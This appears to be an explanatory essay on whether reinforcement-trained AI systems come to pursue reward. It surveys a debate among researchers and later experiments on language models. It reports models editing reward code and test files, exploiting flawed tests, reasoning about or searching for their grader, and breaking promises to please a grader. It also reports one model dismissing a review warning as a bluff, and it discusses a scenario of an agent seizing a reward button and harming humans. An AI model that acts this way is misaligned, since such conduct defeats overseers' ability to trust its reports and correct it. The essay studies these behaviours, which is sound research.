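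Cohen's broad use of "reward" answers the objection that many policies never observe the number that trains them. For him, reward can be any observation that an agent treats as evidence about its goal. A chatbot might learn that "perfect, that's great" from a user means it has done well, and then try to make those words appear by any means available. The objection about preferences still applies, because the chatbot might instead want to help the user and treat the praise as a sign that it has.

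### Are people reinforcement learners?

Cohen thought his critics were relying on a mistaken view of the brain. If people learned all their goals from reward and still didn't devote themselves to pursuing dopamine, that would be evidence that an AI trained on reward might not pursue it either. He read shard theory as claiming that the brain starts out random and learns only by reinforcement, and he replied that people plainly have innate drives. Many remember feeling attracted to others before anyone had touched them romantically, so past rewards from touch can't explain the desire. Shard theorists had argued that it would be hard for genes to locate a learned concept such as death in the brain and attach a fear to it. Cohen summed up their case as "It seems hard. That's it." He suspects that evolution also gave people instincts against easy sources of pleasure, such as chewing food and spitting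 it out when they are full.

The commenter who proposed the monk said that Cohen had misread shard theory, which holds that the brain also learns by predicting its own inputs, and that genes supply hard-coded reward circuits that indirectly shape people's goals. These circuits could explain Cohen's example. If the sight of an attractive person triggers reward by itself, reinforcement could produce a desire for contact before any contact takes place. The exchange offers no evidence that this explanation is correct. Cohen was wrong to say that shard theory includes only reinforcement, but he was right that the analogy with AI depends on how much of human motivation people learn from reward.

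A footnote in Turner's essay raises a further difficulty for the analogy. He guesses that most people about to eat pizza would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. This closely resembles the choice that defines a reward optimizer. Turner doesn't think pleasure is the same as the brain's reward signal, so the example doesn't make people reward optimizers by his definition. But it makes human behaviour much less clear as evidence for either side. His arguments about what updates do and what training selects for don't depend on the analogy.

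### Where each side ended up

In a 2023 forum comment, Cohen acknowledged that he uses "reward" differently from many people. In his usage, an agent is unsure whether its reward is doing what its supervisor hopes for or a physical signal. He argued that even if the agent found the first much more plausible, it would probably think wireheading was worth trying, as long as the test required little sacrifice and the agent had a long future.

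Turner later called his essay the most important post he wrote in 2022 and wished he had used less jargon. He had become less attached to predicting which shards would form, because he no longer expected trained networks to be agents in their own right. He thought the most important AI systems would be language models that people connect to tools and other software.

Turner hadn't changed his mind about reward. At an alignment workshop, he watched Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, argue that reinforcement learning produces agents that maximize reward, then cite Cohen's paper on the next slide. Turner wrote that the paper "advocates a very strong version of" the view that policies will maximize reward because that is the point of reinforcement learning. Turner's description is close to the simplest argument Cohen gave on the podcast, that an agent is unlikely to get far more reward than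 any person without trying to, but it leaves out Cohen's more specific argument about tasks that an agent has to learn as it goes.

A reader suggested that Bengio might have meant only that the training process searches for policies with high reward. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio was talking about the trained policies themselves and how they behave in situations unlike their training. He challenged Bengio during questions and later sent him the essay, but Bengio still disagreed. This worried Turner because Bengio influences AI policy, and he didn't want people to distrust a whole family of training methods because of words like "reward" and "agent". Bengio later worked with Cohen on the 2025 paper about the risks of superintelligent agents.

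## Which training methods produce policies that pursue reward?

When Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target* in 2022, he thought its key lessons applied to reinforcement learning in general, though he had started from model-free methods. In September 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods. He named REINFORCE, which is essentially the update from the cleaning robot example, and PPO, a later refinement that OpenAI and others have used to train language models. Some critics think Turner is wrong even about these methods, and others think the restriction leaves out most of the agents worth worrying about.

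### Does the better strategy win?

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the use of human feedback to train AI systems, objected in a comment that policy gradient methods search for policies that get a lot of reward. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform a policy of trying to complete the task. Both policies get the same reward when reward matches the task, but the reward-seeking policy gets more when they differ, so Christiano expects training to select it over time.

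Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way the human brain does, thought Christiano was giving too little weight to the fact that agents don't try everything. Christiano answered that limited exploration would lead an agent to want task completion instead of reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition". Byrnes replied that the order of events matters. If reward matches task completion in the agent's early experience, the agent may come to want task completion. By the time it is clever enough to see that the two can differ, it may avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

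Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, separated two cases. If reward departs from the designers' wishes only when the AI seizes control of it, an agent could go through training without meeting a situation that favours reward-seeking. But if human raters make small mistakes all the time, an agent can almost always earn slightly more reward by predicting the rating. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that other pressures in training could still favour a policy that earns slightly less. The second case looks much more like how developers train language models, where human raters and automated tests can both make mistakes.

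### Can training reinforce what an agent has not tried?

Turner had asked for a detailed account of how training would make reward an agent's main goal, and the computer scientist Wei Dai offered one. In this account, a curious agent that receives its reward as an input will notice that the number depends on its own behaviour. Later it may ask whether trying to increase the number is a good idea. It might answer "bad", but a slight change to the network that made it answer "good" would raise its expected reward, so training would favour that change. Wei Dai thought this was likely enough to take seriously, though not guaranteed. Turner conceded that he had exaggerated in suggesting that nobody should consider the hypothesis, and said he would edit the essay.

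Pope replied that the algorithm isn't that clever. If the agent never acts on the answer "good", nothing reinforces that answer. Other commenters argued over whether this was right, and a small calculation shows what each side has hold of. Take again the cleaning robot whose graders misjudge 5 rooms in every 100. With probability $p$ it acts on their predicted verdicts and earns 1 per room, and otherwise it simply cleans and earns 0.95 on average. If a single weight $\theta$ sets this probability through $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the expected reward $J$ changes with $\theta$ at the rate

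$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = 0.05 \, p(1-p).$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is between 0 and 1, so the average update favours predicting the verdicts, as Christiano and Wei Dai expect. But it is tiny when $p$ is tiny. With a learning rate of 1 and one average update per room, a robot that starts by predicting verdicts once in 100 rooms will do so half the time after about 2,200 rooms. A robot that starts at one in a million needs about 20 million rooms to reach that point. If $p$ is zero, the robot never changes, as Pope said.

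A lot depends on how often an agent tries reward-seeking before training has favoured it. Daniel Filan, another commenter, pointed out that complicated environments reinforce trying new things. Turner replied that an agent would probably learn to make an exception for things that would change its values for the worse. Language models are a harder case for his argument because, before any reinforcement learning, they have been trained on a lot of text about exams, graders and software tests, so they probably start with a much higher $p$ than a robot with random weights. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse how starting from a language model would change his argument.

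### Policies that learn to plan

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that Turner's restriction excludes the very systems that matter, since capable agents will plan. They disagreed about AlphaZero, which searches ahead using a network's estimates of how good each position is. Turner argued that the network learned these estimates from past rewards, so the whole system might pursue something that used to go along with winning, such as capturing pieces. Gwern answered that a longer search corrects the estimates with actual results, and that such programs readily give up pieces or territory to make victory more certain. This answer is convincing for board games, where a search can reach the end of the game, but an agent in the real world can't search that far, so its learned estimates will always matter.

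Gwern also argued that the restriction fails because a model-free algorithm can train a policy that plans. For example, REINFORCE can train a simple network with no inputs to choose between a left lever that pays 1 and a right lever that pays 0. The network learns to pull the left lever, and if the payouts are swapped after training stops, it keeps pulling left. REINFORCE can also train a network that has a memory and sees its past rewards, with the payouts swapping from time to time during training. After training ends, this network responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever a few times and then switching, although its weights no longer change.

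This shows that policy gradient methods can produce a policy that works out what produces reward and then does it. It doesn't show that the policy would tamper with its reward, because the whole task is to pull the lever that gives reward, so getting reward and doing the task are always the same thing. The network uses reward as evidence about what to do, just as Cohen's video game agent must. Gwern thinks language models can learn such abilities even without reinforcement learning, by imitating the people who wrote their training text.

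### Agents that keep learning

Byrnes expects the most dangerous systems to be model-based agents that never stop learning. Such an agent judges plans by its value function, a learned estimate of how good a plan is. Reward changes this estimate only after the agent has acted. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes imagines that programmers connect an agent's reward to a button on the wall. He thinks that telling the agent about the button would not be enough to make it want presses, but that after it had experienced a few, its value function would rate them very highly and it would plan skilfully to get more. He compares this to addictive drugs, which people get hooked on by trying them, not by hearing about them.

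The agent would then do useful work in exchange for presses, until it found a way to take the button or manipulate the person pressing it. Byrnes expects it to want to wipe out most or all humans, if it could, to stop them from interfering. He agrees with Turner that an agent can understand a source of reward and still refuse to try it. But once the agent has tried that reward, he predicts much the same outcome as Cohen does.

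This agent also differs from Cohen's in what it wants. Training leads it to value a noticeable event just before the reward, such as the sight of someone pressing the button. Byrnes has said that such an agent wouldn't necessarily break open the wall to short-circuit the wire, even if it knew about the wire. In Cohen's terms, it would settle on one of the many proximal models without testing the rest, but it could still endanger people near the button.

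One reader doubted even this, since drug users often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes replied that people have other drives that compete with it, whereas in his scenario the programmers first remove the agent's other motivations. His prediction therefore applies most directly to an agent that has few other sources of reward. It also assumes that a few button presses happen during learning, which designers who use a button as the reward will routinely supply.

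### What experiments on language models measure

Developers use the term "reward hacking" for getting reward in ways the designers didn't intend, which covers three things that need to be distinguished here. A model may exploit a flawed test, for example by writing code that works only for the cases the test checks. It may alter the reward process, such as by editing the test file. Or it may value reward for its own sake and choose it even when it serves no other goal. Cohen predicts that advanced agents will alter the reward process, while in his essay Turner mainly denies that they will value reward above everything else.

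In the 2024 paper *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of increasingly serious exploits, and it occasionally went on to rewrite the code that calculated its reward. They designed the series to lead toward this kind of tampering, and they didn't establish whether the model valued reward for its own sake.

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave a model programming problems that each included an incorrect test case. They used a prompt that encouraged the model to exploit the tests, discarded every solution that did so, and trained the model on the honest solutions without that prompt. After training, the model exploited tests more often, even on problems of the same kind as those in training.

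The reasoning that came with the honest solutions probably caused the reward hacking. According to an analysis of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, half of the reasoning mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noticed that a test was wrong. This supports Turner's claim that training strengthens ways of thinking, whatever the designers meant to encourage. It also suggests that accurate feedback may not prevent reward hacking. However, the experiment measured only the exploitation of flawed tests, and a stated intention to pass tests may reflect only the aim of finishing the problem. Azarbal has also described the reverse procedure, which generates answers under prompts that discourage misbehaviour and reinforces them under more tolerant prompts.

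Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that rewarding a model for exploits could lead it to misbehave in unrelated situations. When the training prompts described the exploits as acceptable, the model still learned them, but the wider misbehaviour went away. Here, too, what the model learned from rewards for the same behaviour depended on the context, as Turner would expect. The effect of changing the prompts would be harder to explain if the model had simply learned to get reward by any means. Changing the prompts may not fully solve the problem, since Jan Dubiński and colleagues reported in 2026 that such measures can hide misbehaviour that reappears in particular contexts.

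### Reasoning about the grader

More recently, in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied "metagaming", their term for reasoning about grading or supervision that is not part of the task's scenario. They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both ability and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). On the alignment tests, the share of responses in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on tests of that kind. The model also searched more often for a program that might be grading it.

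The model very rarely succeeded at reward hacking during this stretch of training. This is some evidence against the simplest version of Christiano's argument, in which training favours reward-seeking because it gets more reward when reward and the task differ. Training may instead favour thinking about the grader because it helps a model work out what an unclear task requires, which is how Cohen thinks an agent would learn unfamiliar games.

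The study measured reasoning, which is weak evidence about motives. *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a November 2026 study, makes the same distinction by recording separately whether a model mentions a grader and whether it gives the grader as a reason to answer. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical essay, objects to the idea of reasoning "outside" the story, arguing that any capable model will consider what real process produced the text it is reading. Later training also made the evidence harder to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had acquired better motives or had stopped writing its reasoning down.

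Agents' actions also provide some evidence. In June 2026, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to uncover information about a task's hidden tests. This is evidence that the model exploited the test, not that it valued reward for its own sake.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* (2026) comes closer to Turner's own test. The researchers asked versions of o3 for one kind of number, such as an even number, but included a line in the prompt hinting that an odd number would earn reward. A version from late in reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than either an early version or the o3 that OpenAI released. The late version also followed the hint when the line used "score" or "grade", but not when it used "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just obeying whatever stood out. It sometimes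 followed the hint even when told that doing so would be misaligned and unwanted. When told that people would review its reasoning, it often decided that the warning was a bluff.

A model that gives the wrong number because it expects reward is choosing as Turner's reward optimizer would. But the model did not do this every time, and the "reward" was only a word in a prompt. The model exploited a hint about grading but had no opportunity to alter the grader.

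### Changing what a model believes about reward

A prompt that mentions a grader may look like a trap, and some models' outputs identify it as one. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed models' beliefs before testing them, by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Neither set described how an AI behaves, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

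The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
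| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken the promise at a similarly high rate before it saw any documents. It did so about as often after learning that leadership wanted honesty, but almost never after learning that the grader did. In one example, the model recalled that leadership treats a broken promise as a failure, reasoned that the grader only runs tests, and broke its promise.

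The researchers found the same trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 increasingly followed the grader rather than users, leadership or an invented European law. When the documents instead described conflicts among users, leadership and the law, the results changed much less during training. The trend was clear on some tests and mixed on others, and all the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks.

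This is the strongest evidence against the idea that trained models will have only weak motives related to reward, and it also weakens Pope's reply to Wei Dai. The invented documents gave the models no reward, yet the late version changed its behaviour to suit their description of the grader. Like the planning robot that had never pressed its own button, it could act on a prediction about reward it had not experienced. An earlier study, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), also used invented documents to teach a model what its graders favoured, and the model then behaved accordingly. Keeping an agent away from the button, as Turner recommends, would give less protection against a model that can learn about the button by reading.

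Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks. Both had learned to get reward by editing the test files, which were part of the reward process. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that the models had learned something broader than how to edit them. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, notes that reward hacking and reward-seeking don't imply each other. A model can edit tests just out of habit, and a model that cares about its grader can still behave well.

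Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic found a representation of the grader inside its model Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed this representation, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. At least in that setting, representing the grader helped the model get reward, as Christiano would predict.

None of these experiments establishes that a model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues measured whether beliefs about the grader change what a model does, but a model might please its grader to protect some other goal from retraining. Pope had suggested a similar motive for seizing a reward button. The motive would matter once graders lost their power over the model, because a model that had only been protecting another goal would have no reason to keep pleasing them.

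In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a commenter argued that o3 must have been pursuing immediate reward, because a model with a secret long-term plan wouldn't expose it just to raise a number. The post's author disagreed, replying that nobody had yet trained the model to hide such behaviour and that it often convinced itself it wouldn't get caught. The author added that a model with a long-term goal could also have picked up the habit of grabbing reward because it worked in training. The author concluded that, for the late version of o3, "we can't tell what it is".
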